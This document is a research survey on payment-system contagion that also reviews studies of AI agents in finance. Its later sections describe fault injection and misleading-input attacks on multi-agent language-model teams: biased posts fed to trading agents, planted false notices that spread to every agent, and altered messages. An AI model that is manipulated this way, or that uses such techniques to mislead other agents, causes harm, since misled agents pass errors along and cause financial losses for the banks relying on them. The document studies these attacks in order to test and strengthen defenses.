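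The Federal Reserve lent about $45 billion on 12 September through its discount window, where banks can borrow against collateral. It normally lent well under $1 billion a day this way. It also bought securities with new reserves through open market operations, which reached about $81 billion on 14 September. With far more money in their accounts, banks could pay without waiting for incoming payments, and borrowing at the discount window fell back within days.

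The events of 2001 are the clearest American example of banks holding back payments, as they do in the hoarding scenario. But they are poor evidence for the scenario's numbers, because banks held far smaller reserves then than in 2018 and the physical damage hit several of them at once.

### A real cyberattack on a service provider

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) describes the closest real match for the simulated cyberattacks. Attackers broke into a technology company through which some US banks sent their Fedwire payments. The company shut down its systems to limit the damage, and the outage lasted several days. Kotidis and Schreft had access to confidential payment records. They don't disclose the company's name, the date or the exact duration, and they give the effects as percentages instead of dollar amounts.

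The Fedwire cyberattack study compared the attacked company's client banks with banks that did not depend on it, before and during the attack. On the first and worst day, the clients sent 33% fewer payments than the other banks, and 46% less by value. The clients had enough money, but had to use slower manual methods, for which staff needed prior authorisation and had to prove their identity.

Even so, the attack disrupted only 0.32% of all Fedwire payments that day, partly because most Fedwire payments come from a few very large banks, which usually connect to the system directly. Without the manual methods, the clients could have sent nothing, and the figure would have been 0.7%. On the last day, the provider restored service to many of its clients, which reduced the number of disrupted payments by 62%.

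Banks that did not use the provider received less money from banks that did. A bank's exposure is the share of its incoming payments that normally came from the provider's clients. A 1% increase in exposure was associated with a 0.7% fall in payments from those clients on the first day of the attack. The effect was about half as large in the middle of the attack and no longer detectable on the last day.

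To replace the missing money, smaller exposed banks, especially those with low reserves, tended to borrow at the Federal Reserve's discount window. Larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest used their own reserves. Kotidis and Schreft infer that the shortages were significant, since the banks accepted the cost of covering them.

A third round would have begun if the exposed banks had also sent much less. Their payments fell somewhat, but the drop was just short of statistical significance. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, and these banks used the extra hours to catch up. The provider's clients used them too, sending 6% more by value on the first day than they otherwise could have. They held their larger payments until later in the day, as banks had done on 11 September 2001. When each payment takes longer to send, banks can keep more money moving by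 using the available time for the largest ones.

### When customers remember

The Fedwire records show how banks behaved, but customers may react later. Amouzgar (2026), in *Modeling Trust and Liquidity Under Payment System Stress*, simulated people whose card payments fail and who may then withdraw their money from the bank. Each customer has a score between 0 and 1 for bad experiences, called a scar:

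*new scar* = *ρ* · *old scar* + *γ* (if a payment has just failed)

Here *ρ* is the share of the old scar that remains after each step, and *γ* is the amount each failure adds. The score cannot rise above 1. With *ρ* = 0.95 and *γ* = 0.1, the score of a customer whose payments keep failing reaches 0.29 after three failures and 0.53 after six. If the threshold for withdrawing is 0.5, the customer withdraws only at the sixth failure. By then the card system may already be recovering, even though some payments still fail.

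A customer withdraws money only if they have a large scar, have begun to avoid the card system, and believe that the problem is widespread. That belief depends on how many of their acquaintances avoid cards and on what shops tell people. In the simulations, withdrawals peaked after the worst point of the outage, often while the card system was recovering. Letting customers use instant transfers instead reduced the peak share of people avoiding cards by one or two percentage points, but did not reliably reduce total withdrawals.

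The delay follows from four assumptions:

- Memories of failed payments and fears about the system fade gradually.
- Customers act only after crossing fixed thresholds.
- Shops keep up their warnings for some time after the problem is over.
- Once the worst has passed, the card system improves steadily, whatever customers do.

Amouzgar shows mathematically that withdrawals can peak late under these conditions, not that they always will. The model includes no lending between banks and no central bank, and Amouzgar did not fit it to a real incident. Its customers also follow fixed rules, unlike the AI agents that other researchers have used as depositors. The attack on the service provider affected payments between banks most on the first day, so it is not evidence of a delayed peak in that effect. It does not rule out a later peak in customer withdrawals, which Kotidis and Schreft did not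 study.

### How well the simulations hold up

Eisenbach and colleagues cite the attack on the service provider as confirmation of the dynamics in their simulations. It does confirm the basic mechanism, in which banks that cannot pay leave other banks short of money, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the damage. The simulations stopped payments from a bank at the centre of Fedwire, or from several large and medium-sized banks that shared a provider, whereas the real attack disrupted less than half a percent of payments.

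It also revealed helpful behaviour that the simulations leave out. The client banks found other ways to send payments, and the exposed banks borrowed money and worked late. Upper's objection therefore covers both the panic that spreads a failure and the improvisation that contains it, since a test with fixed behaviour leaves out both. Adding hoarding without backup procedures or borrowing corrects only the first omission.

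The Federal Reserve supplied money in all three American episodes. Its lending was decisive in 1985 and 2001, as central banks' promises of money had been after Herstatt's failure. In the attack on the service provider, lending helped alongside manual payment methods, the banks' own reserves, longer opening hours and the repair of the provider's systems. The automatic rules of a payment system did not end any of the four episodes on their own. A simulation without a central bank can still help estimate how much money the central bank might have to provide.

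Such lending works because the shortage is of money, which a central bank can create. In *Payments Failure*, Allen (2021) warns that technical failures at different payment companies could set each other off, causing a crisis more like a rolling blackout than a bank run. Loans would not get the companies' computers working again. AI agents that have received wrong information have a similar problem, because no institution can give them the right information while someone looks for the error.

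## AI decisions inside a payment system: the UK settlement model and the cash manager experiment

In the Fedwire simulation, researchers had to invent the rule by which banks hold back payments. If a bank let an AI agent make that decision, economists could observe the agent itself in a simulated crisis. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, took a first step by giving a language model the job of a bank's cash manager. The two economists work at the Bank of Canada and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that central banks own.

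A cash manager decides at the start of the day how much to borrow from the central bank, which ties up collateral. The manager then chooses which payments to send at once and which to hold until more money comes in.

Aldasoro and Desai used o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that works through a problem in steps before it answers. They did not train it in payments and gave it only a few sentences about the bank's position. They asked each question ten times, each in a new session so that the model could not draw on its earlier answers. The newer GPT-5 gave similar answers in the main scenarios.

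### Three decisions about small sums

| Money available | Payments waiting | What the model knew about the future | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | two of $1 | an urgent $10 payment might come next period | hold both | 10 of 10 |
| $10 | $1 and $2 | 90% chance of receiving $2 this period; 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period | send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
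| the model decides, at a cost of 1.5% | $5 | 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of two periods; 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second | set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

The first answer is cautious, since sending both small payments would leave the bank $2 short if the urgent payment came. But the model still held both payments in all ten runs when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5%, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1%. The answer stayed the same when Aldasoro and Desai replaced "urgent" with similar words or changed the amounts from dollars to billions of dollars.

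Aldasoro and Desai see a clear precautionary motive in these answers. Another explanation is that the model paid little attention to the probability. Let *p* be the chance of the urgent payment, *u* the cost of delaying one urgent dollar, and *d* the cost of delaying one ordinary dollar. Holding back is worthwhile only if

*p* · 10 · *u* > 2 · *d*

At a probability of 0.5%, holding back the two small payments therefore makes sense only if an urgent dollar costs more than 40 times as much to delay as an ordinary one. At 0.1%, it must cost more than 200 times as much. The question gave no costs, so the model may have assumed that a late urgent payment would be a disaster. The third scenario does state the costs, and there an urgent dollar costs only 1.5 times as much to delay. At that ratio, holding back the small payments would make sense only if the chance of the urgent one were above 13%.

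In the second scenario, sending the $1 payment was no safer than sending the $2 payment. If the expected $2 arrives, the bank has $11 after sending $1 or $10 after sending $2, enough for the urgent payment either way. If it does not arrive, the bank is short in both cases. By sending $1, the model took the same 5% risk of a shortfall as it would have by sending $2, but settled half as much. Aldasoro and Desai also say this answer was not fully optimal. If the timing allowed, the bank could have avoided the risk by waiting for the expected $2 to arrive before sending the $2 payment.

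The third answer was right, but part of the reasoning behind it was wrong. The model considered what would happen if both incoming payments failed to arrive and put the chance of having to borrow at 0.045%. But one missing payment is enough to leave the bank short, so the chance is

0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.8%

or about 40 times higher. The error made no difference here because setting aside another $5 would have cost more than the risk it removed. It could matter at a bank where a late urgent payment does more damage.

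In these scenarios the model only gave advice, which a person would have to carry out. Aldasoro and Desai also had an agent complete an online multiple-choice form on its own. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to refer these to a person. But the test was fairly easy, because the possible answers included verifying or flagging the payment, which hinted that something might be wrong.

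### When the other bank has the same cash manager

The model took the chance of receiving money as given, but in a payment system that chance depends on what other cash managers decide. Suppose Ash and Birch both use the model in the second scenario, and each expects the $2 that the other owes it. Each copy of the model puts the chance of receiving the money at 90%, sends its $1 payment to some other bank, and holds back its $2 payment. Neither $2 payment arrives, although the banks could have paid each other and ended up with as much money as before.

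Each copy's answer looks sensible on its own, so testing either copy alone would not have found a problem. A central queue that offsets payments, like the one in Australia, could settle the two $2 payments against each other, but only if the agents submitted them, because a payment that an agent holds back inside its own bank is invisible to the system.

Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that their agent considered only its own costs and risks. They propose placing many such agents in a payment system simulator to study gridlock. Castro and colleagues, whom they cite, had earlier trained two agents together in a simulated payment system, but those agents learned by trial and error and did not use a language model.

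Copies of the same model also may not all do the same thing. The European Central Bank (ECB) describes an experiment in which language models played investors who could stay in a fund or withdraw. When economic theory allowed either outcome, the models formed different beliefs about what the others would do. A group of AI cash managers might therefore all hold back payments, all send them, or split, and ten runs with a single agent cannot show which.

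### From a misleading input to a failed bank

Aldasoro and Desai gave their agent correct information, but in an August 2026 study that uses the UK's RTGS system as its example, researchers examined what might happen when the information is misleading. They combined a structured search for hazards, tests of how far misleading inputs shift a model's trading advice, and a contagion model that simulates the bank failures resulting from those shifts at different levels and concentrations of AI use.

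Safety engineers have an established method for the search, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is common in aviation, rail and defence, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). In a pilot at Google, two engineers used it part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

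As *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) explains, engineers using the method first name the losses they want to prevent. They then map who controls what, look for commands that would be dangerous if given wrongly or not given, and work out how each could lead to a loss. At a bank, the loss might be an urgent payment that misses its deadline. The dangerous command would be to hold back the payment when the bank could afford it, and the cause might be an out-of-date account balance. Outage simulations leave out this case, in which the computers work and the bank has the money but does not send the payment.

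STPA does not estimate how likely such a case is or how much it would cost, so the later steps have to supply numbers, including the size of the shift in a model's advice. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured such shifts in teams of trading agents, where analyst agents read social media and other sources and a coordinator agent draws on their views. The researchers added misleading posts that looked harmless, then measured how far the analysts' and coordinator's beliefs moved and how the trading results changed.

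Some team designs and coordinator instructions dampened the effect, so the team's final action may change less than one analyst's advice does.

Misleading input can also arise without an attacker. Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which monitors risks to the UK financial system. In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, he asked whether a tiny change in market prices could flip an AI trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell" through bad luck alone.

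The last step is the contagion model. An invented example has ten banks, nine with capital of £100 million and a weaker one with £60 million. A misleading input causes one AI model to make an error, and every bank that uses the model, including the weaker one, loses the same amount. A bank fails when its losses reach its capital, and each failure costs every surviving bank £20 million.

| Loss at each misled bank (£ million) | Failures if four banks use the model | Failures if eight banks use the model |
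|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 to just under 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 or more | 4 | 10 |

At £80 million, the weak bank fails at once, and each of the other misled banks then loses its last £20 million and fails too. If four banks fail, each of the remaining six loses £80 million and survives. If eight fail, each of the remaining two loses £160 million and also fails.

Suppose instead that the eight banks were split evenly between two models. If each bank using the weak bank's model lost £80 million, there would be four failures instead of ten, as long as the input did not cause an error in the other model too. In this example, the damage depends more on how many banks use the model that fails than on how many use AI.

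The result is also sensitive to small changes in the size of the shock. With eight banks on one model, a loss of £79 million per bank causes one failure, but a loss of £80 million brings down the whole system. A small error in the researchers' estimate of the loss could therefore change the result.

### What bad advice costs a bank

That loss is the hardest number to estimate, because a test of advice does not measure money. If a model changes its recommendation from "buy" to "strong sell", the bank's loss still depends on what happens next. In a simple form,

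*loss* = *amount the advice would trade* × *share carried out* × *price move against the bank*

Suppose that two banks receive the same bad advice, to trade £500 million of securities:

| | A person stops the trading early | The agent trades automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the advice would trade | £500 million | £500 million |
| Share carried out | 20% | 100% |
| Price move against the bank | 4% | 16% |
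| Loss | £4 million | £80 million |

None of the ten banks would fail after a loss of £4 million, but all of them would fail after a loss of £80 million if eight used the model. The shift in advice is the same in both cases, so measuring it more precisely would not show which outcome is more likely.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the results of an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave. Of the firms that answered the full survey, about 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

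These figures suggest it is unrealistic to assume that every bank automatically acts on all AI advice. But they count firms, not the value of trades, so one very large bank with an autonomous trading agent could matter more than many small ones without. Human control may also be weaker than it sounds if an employee has to approve hundreds of recommendations a day.

The price move is harder to estimate because it depends on how many banks make the same mistake. If one bank sells, other traders may buy at close to the old price. If eight banks sell the same securities at once, they push the price down, so greater concentration increases both the number of banks that lose money and the loss at each one. Sua and colleagues measured the effect on trading results directly, which is better than inferring it from a change in beliefs, but they used backtests, which run a trading strategy on past data.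 The simulated trades in a standard backtest cannot move the recorded prices, so it has the same limitation as a replay of past payments.

A trading loss also does not always leave a bank short of cash. A bank that wrongly sells securities loses capital if it sells too cheaply, but it receives money when the sale settles and may be able to make more payments that day. Wrongly buying securities can leave a bank short of cash even if their price never falls, because the bank has to pay for them. A contagion model that treats every trading loss as a failure to pay could therefore misjudge which banks are in danger. Northcott's Canadian study avoided this problem by setting separate thresholds for capital and cash.

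A bank can also limit its losses from bad advice. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of academic designs for AI trading systems, names two controls that do this, limits that check an order before it reaches the market and kill switches that stop trading. It found no descriptions of designs with such controls outside the language model, where a misled model could not override them. With a limit of £100 million on its total orders, the automatic trader in the example would lose £16 million instead of £80 million, however bad the advice was. Real banks may have limits that the academic designs lack, so failure counts based on those designs could be too high.

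The thresholds from such a model are therefore more useful than its predicted number of failures. A bank can compare a threshold of £80 million with the largest loss its own limits allow, without knowing how likely anyone is to mislead its agent.

### What UK authorities have decided

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for stress tests designed specifically for AI. According to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank replied that it was working to add AI scenarios to several kinds of cyber and operational tests. These would build on existing cyber stress tests of the whole financial system. The Bank did not commit to creating a separate AI stress test.

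Cyber and operational tests mainly examine systems that break down or come under attack. Aldasoro and Desai's agent would therefore pass such a test if it kept running, even if several copies were holding back each other's payments.

The FPC's scenarios in the July report also concern cyberattacks. In the best case, firms use AI to repair weaknesses in their software faster than attackers can exploit them, although hurried repairs can cause outages. In a less favourable case, large firms defend themselves well, but failures at shared suppliers disrupt many firms at once. In the worst case, known weaknesses pile up across the system faster than firms can fix them. The FPC also asks whether the most important services need a backup that could provide a minimum level of service, a question still under study.

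The idea of testing AI contagion across firms has come mainly from the AI Consortium, a group of people from banks, technology companies and other organisations. Officials from the Bank of England and the FCA chair its meetings. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop that distinguished fast from slow contagion. A breakdown at a supplier could affect many firms within minutes, while similar errors might build up slowly and become visible only when someone compared several firms.

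Slow contagion of this kind would be easy to miss in payment records. If AI cash managers at several banks each delayed payments a little longer than necessary, no single bank's behaviour would look alarming, but the whole system might need more money to settle the same payments.

Workshop members suggested that effective tests might have to cover several firms together. They also warned against forecasting particular outcomes and preferred war games, exercises in which participants work through a simulated crisis. These are the members' own views and do not indicate future policy. The consortium planned to publish its final findings later in 2026.

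Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the concern at a European Central Bank conference in June 2026 that AI agents with similar training could respond to a shock in the same way at the same moment (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Each agent might act rationally and still make a fall in prices worse.

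One possible response is a kill switch, an emergency stop that can halt a single firm's system. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) describes this as an idea the central bank is exploring, not a rule it has adopted. A circuit breaker has a similar purpose but usually pauses trading in a whole market when prices move too far.

Stopping an agent that manages payments would be riskier. A bank that switched off its AI cash manager without a replacement would become a liquidity sink, as it would in an outage. An emergency stop would therefore need a backup, such as simple fixed rules or employees who could take over within minutes.

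In November 2026, the FPC judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter. But the committee warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to react, even if each agent worked as intended. It called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

In Project Logos, the Bank of England and the BIS Innovation Hub are also studying AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets. A simulation in which the agents' trades move prices could provide some of the missing evidence on how bad decisions become losses. Testing how AI cash managers respond to each other's delayed payments would instead require a payment system simulator with an agent at each bank.

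## One faulty agent in a team of AI agents: fault-injection experiments

The UK contagion model requires an estimate of how far one misleading input shifts an AI system's decision. Researchers can measure this by fault injection. They give a team of language-model agents a task, deliberately make one agent or message faulty, and compare the result with that of a run without the fault. In much the same way, the payment tests simulate one bank's failure and recalculate the other banks' positions.

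### Matching each fault to a healthy run

A replay of past payments gives the same result every time, so any change comes from the simulated failure. But a team of agents may fail a task even when no fault has been injected, then succeed at the next attempt. Researchers therefore pair faulty runs with fault-free runs of the same task. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes 275 recorded runs from five agent systems, with ten types of fault and matching fault-free runs.

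Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, measure the damage in a way that leaves out tasks the team could not do anyway:

*loss* = *tasks that succeed in the healthy run but fail with the fault* ÷ *tasks that succeed in the healthy run*

Suppose a healthy team completes 60 of 100 tasks, and 45 of those 60 fail once a message goes missing. The loss is 75%.

### Stopping and being wrong

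When the sorting agent at the help desk stops, the request stays open, but when it mislabels a request, nothing looks wrong. Zhou and colleagues injected both kinds of fault into the messages between agents. They ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work.

Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. This rate varied moderately by type of fault, from 73.4% for messages that arrived too late to 85.5% for messages with parts missing. The type of fault had a much larger effect on whether anything looked wrong at the time. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the team carries on without an immediate sign of trouble and fails later.

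| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Message arrives with required parts missing | 76.2% |
| Message arrives with altered content | 26.3% |
| Team receives an out-of-date message | 10.0% |
| Request to an agent never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence for the final decision arrives too late or never | 0% |

A firm that sees a message is missing can repeat the task, but it has no reason to repeat one that seems to be going well. Zhou and colleagues set a strict standard for success, so the failure rates need careful interpretation. In one silent failure, the team gave the right answer, but the run counted as failed because the message had lost evidence the answer was supposed to rest on.

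Single agents show a similar weakness when their tools fail. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups passed about 92% of tests when a tool failed openly, but only about 48% when it returned bad data. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) therefore separates plausible wrong answers in its tests from faults that software can detect, such as a tool that does not respond.

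Most of the team experiments test only agents that give wrong output. Zhou and colleagues also test missing messages, but a single lost message is a much smaller fault than an agent that stays silent for the whole task. The outage simulations test silent participants but never falsified payments.

### Chains, hierarchies and open discussion

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared six existing agent systems with two to five agents each. The teams wrote short programs, solved arithmetic puzzles, translated sentences and judged which of two texts was better. All agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

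The researchers made one agent in each team faulty without telling the others. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages, by default changing a fifth of the lines in each one. Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6%, compared with 9.9% in arithmetic, 5.4% in judging texts and 4.7% in translation. A single error can break a program but leaves a translation mostly right.

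Obvious errors did less harm than subtle ones. Teams coped better with syntax errors than with valid code that did the wrong thing. In three systems, performance improved when the share of faulty lines rose from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed the problem and asked for corrections. Some teams did better with an injected error than without one, because the request to fix it led them to fix an older mistake too. A cascade test that tries only large errors could therefore miss the more dangerous small ones. The payment tests don't have this problem, because a larger shortfall never does less harm than a smaller one.

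Team structure also mattered, but Huang et al. and Zhou et al. seem to disagree about which structure is safest. The table gives the average drop in performance from Huang et al. and the share of tasks completed despite a fault from Zhou et al.

| Study | Structure | What the deciding agent receives | Result with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | chain | one result, passed along | 23.7% drop |
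| Huang and colleagues | flat | one result, revised in discussion | 10.5% drop |
| Huang and colleagues | hierarchy | several agents' versions | 5.5% drop |
| Zhou and colleagues | chain | one copy of the evidence | 3.3% completed |
| Zhou and colleagues | hierarchy | one copy of the evidence | 3.2% completed |
| Zhou and colleagues | flat | two copies by separate routes | 53.0% completed |

The two studies use the same names for different team structures. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, a higher-level agent could compare several answers to the same question, while the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy received evidence from only one worker. In both studies, the safest team was the one whose deciding agent had more than one source. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, because Huang and colleagues report larger drops for hierarchies in their conclusion, of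 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods.

Zhou and colleagues partly built their result into the design. The second route in the flat team carried a copy of the worker's evidence from before the fault, so it was bound to help when the fault hit the other copy. When evidence was lost on its way to the decision, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the other teams'. When an earlier message was lost, the difference was less than one point. If the worker itself had been wrong, both routes would have carried the same error.

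Timing mattered because teams could recover some lost information. In the website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which a chain or hierarchy lost a tool's result halfway through. A later result reached the team in 82 runs, of which 74 succeeded. All 28 runs without a later result failed. When the final evidence was lost, no agent used a tool again and every run failed. In an agent team, a late fault can do more harm than an early one because there is no time left to repair it, whereas late outages in payment systems usually do less harm.

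### How far one error travels

Those two studies measure the team's final result. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, also counted how many agents adopted an error, which is closer to counting failed banks. In teams built with six common software frameworks, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. An agent counted as adopting the error if it repeated or relied on the notice, but not if it rejected it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error, including in some teams with a reviewer.

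Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation. Let *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the error in round *t*, *β* the probability that one agent passes it to another in a round, and *δ* the probability that an agent drops it. Then

*s*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) · *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)) · [1 − Π<sub>j</sub> (1 − *β* · *s*<sub>j</sub>(*t*))]

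where the product runs over the agents whose output agent *i* reads. The first term covers agents that already hold the error and keep it, and the second covers those that newly adopt it.

The researchers fitted *β* and *δ* to the observed runs:

| Structure | *β* | *δ* | Agents holding the error at the end, in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Coordinator with workers | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
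| All agents read each other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

In teams where all agents read each other, each message was much less likely to pass on the error, perhaps because agents could compare it with other messages, but agents also saw the error more often. An agent that reads three others, all holding the error, adopts it in the next round with a probability of 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. In every structure *δ* was close to zero, so agents hardly ever corrected themselves.

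In this model an agent has no equivalent of a bank's capital, and a single message can be enough to spread an error. Researchers can estimate *β* and *δ* only by running the team many times, and the values may change with the task, the AI model or the wording of the error.

Xie and colleagues also derive a rule, which they describe as a rough guide, that a small error grows at first when *β* · *ρ* > *δ*. Here *ρ*, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network feeds back into itself. For five agents that all read each other, *ρ* is 4, so *β* · *ρ* is about 1.5, far above the *δ* of 0.025. In a strictly one-way chain, *ρ* is zero, so the rule predicts no growth even though an error can travel the whole chain.

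Where a failure starts matters among agents, as it does among banks. In two frameworks where a coordinator directs workers, an error planted at the coordinator reached every agent. An error planted at a worker reached 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other. Huang and colleagues found a smaller difference. In one system, the score for writing programs fell to 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and to 29.3 when the agent following them was faulty. Most agent experiments make only one chosen role faulty, so unlike Northcott's simulations, they cannot show which participants are most dangerous.

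Early correction limited the spread. When Xie and colleagues corrected the error at the second step, it had affected one round of work, compared with 3.9 rounds when they corrected it at the sixth. An error left alone for longer has more rounds to affect, which explains some of this increase, so the figures do not show that agents became harder to persuade.

### Errors that nobody planted

A planted error may differ from the errors that agents make on their own. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team without injecting faults. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

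The study's best-known finding is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often teams fail. The third column below is calculated from the average success rates.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Extra-work factor |
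|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| All agents discuss | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator with workers | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator, with some discussion between workers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues estimated that failures increased about 1.1 to 1.3 times. After they controlled for other differences between teams, the extra-work factor on its own did not significantly predict performance.

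Independent agents did worst even though they produced several answers to the same task. The last agent in those teams joined the answers together without comparing them. A second answer therefore helps only if some agent checks it against the first.

The main source on the causes of such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues. As Xie and colleagues summarise it, the study sorted failures in more than 1,600 records of agent teams into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Unclear instructions and poor delegation were recurring causes. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes misalignment between agents as a breakdown in the flow of critical information. Many of these failures have no single faulty agent, so a test that makes one agent fail would not reproduce them.

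### Biased posts in a trading team

Sua and colleagues traced an error from outside a team of agents to a financial loss. Three analyst agents, covering social media, news and company accounts, report to a coordinator, and other components check the risk and place the trade. The researchers replayed trading in Apple shares for November 2021 with biased posts in the social media feed, using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the model.

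They calculated the belief shift of the social media analyst and of the coordinator as follows:

*belief shift* = average over all trading days of (*forecast with biased posts* − *forecast without them*)

A negative value means that the agent became more pessimistic about the share. When 75% of the posts the analyst read were biased, all negatively, the analyst's forecast shifted by −1.41 and the coordinator's by −0.59. The coordinator's shift was about 42% of the analyst's because the other two analysts still had sound information. Posts with randomly positive or negative bias did little harm because their effects largely cancelled out.

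When the share of negative posts rose from 15% to 30%, the coordinator's belief shift grew by a third, but the loss of return over the month grew more than fivefold, from 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. A test at 15% alone would therefore have made the team look safe. Above 30%, the loss increased only slowly.

Sua and colleagues then changed the structure of the team and repeated the tests with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the results, averaged over five runs, when 75% of the posts were negative.

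| Structure | Final belief shift, gpt-4o-mini | Change in return, gpt-4o-mini (percentage points) | Change in return, Qwen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | −1.39 | −5.4 | −4.7 |
| One coordinator | −0.59 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Two coordinators that consult each other | −0.48 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| One coordinator looks for reasons to buy, another for reasons to sell | −0.59 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
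| Three coordinators, each focused on a different pair of sources | −0.40 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

With both models, the three designs with several coordinators lost much less than the other two. In the last design, one coordinator's forecast hardly changed, apparently because it relied on news and company accounts rather than social media. As in the flat team with two routes for its evidence, sound information reached the final decision by a path that the fault did not affect.

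A team with one coordinator lost less than a single agent with gpt-4o-mini but more with Qwen. The belief shift also predicted the loss poorly. With gpt-4o-mini, the team with one coordinator had the same final shift as the team with separate buying and selling coordinators but lost more than three times as much. A contagion model that converts a shift in advice directly into a loss could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

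These findings all come from one stock in one month. Sua and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ in a long market decline, when persistently negative posts may sometimes be right.

### What a checking agent catches and costs

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. They told every agent to challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector agent that read all messages and corrected them. In a chain of three agents that wrote programs, the team solved 76.2% of the problems with no faulty agent and 43.3% with a faulty programmer. Challenges raised the faulty team's score to 70.7%, and the inspector raised it to 74.4%. Using both raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

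This probably overstates how much a checker would help in practice, because the researchers planted mistakes that the underlying model could often recognise. A checker running on the same model may miss mistakes an agent makes on its own. Zhou and colleagues found a related limit when they tried to recover lost evidence. Recovery worked as long as one route remained unaffected, but failed if the same fault had reached every route.

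Xie and colleagues also measured the cost of their checking software in tokens, the pieces of text by which companies usually charge for the use of a model. The software splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictory claims back to the agent for correction and can look for outside evidence on uncertain ones. For the tests, the researchers planted one false claim in each task.

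| Checking | Tasks with a usable, error-free result | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Software blocks contradictions only | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Software also verifies uncertain claims from influential agents | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Software verifies all uncertain claims | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The first step up from self-review used few extra tokens relative to the improvement it produced. Moving from the second row to the last added about 36,000 tokens per task and produced five more good results in every 100 tasks. If failed tasks use about as many tokens as successful ones, each additional good result took roughly 730,000 tokens. In normal use, most tasks would not contain an error like the planted one. If only one in 100 did, each additional good result would take about 100 times as many tokens,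 unless the checks also caught other mistakes.

When the software looked for false claims but did not block them, only 3.1% of results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any protection, and the team used nearly five times as many tokens. A rival method that judged whole messages instead of single claims blocked too much. It kept the error out of 79% of results, but only 11% of tasks ended with a result that was both error-free and usable.

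A coordinator that checks the workers' results also takes time. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams with such a coordinator needed 27.7 turns per task on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. These teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at once, but 50% worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the last.

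### Small teams, short tasks and older models

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, and most of the other teams were smaller. A failure in a payment system can spread among dozens of banks over several rounds, but a failure in a team of three has almost no agents left to reach after the first round. The agents also work on one task for one owner, unlike banks or the AI agents in simulated bank runs.

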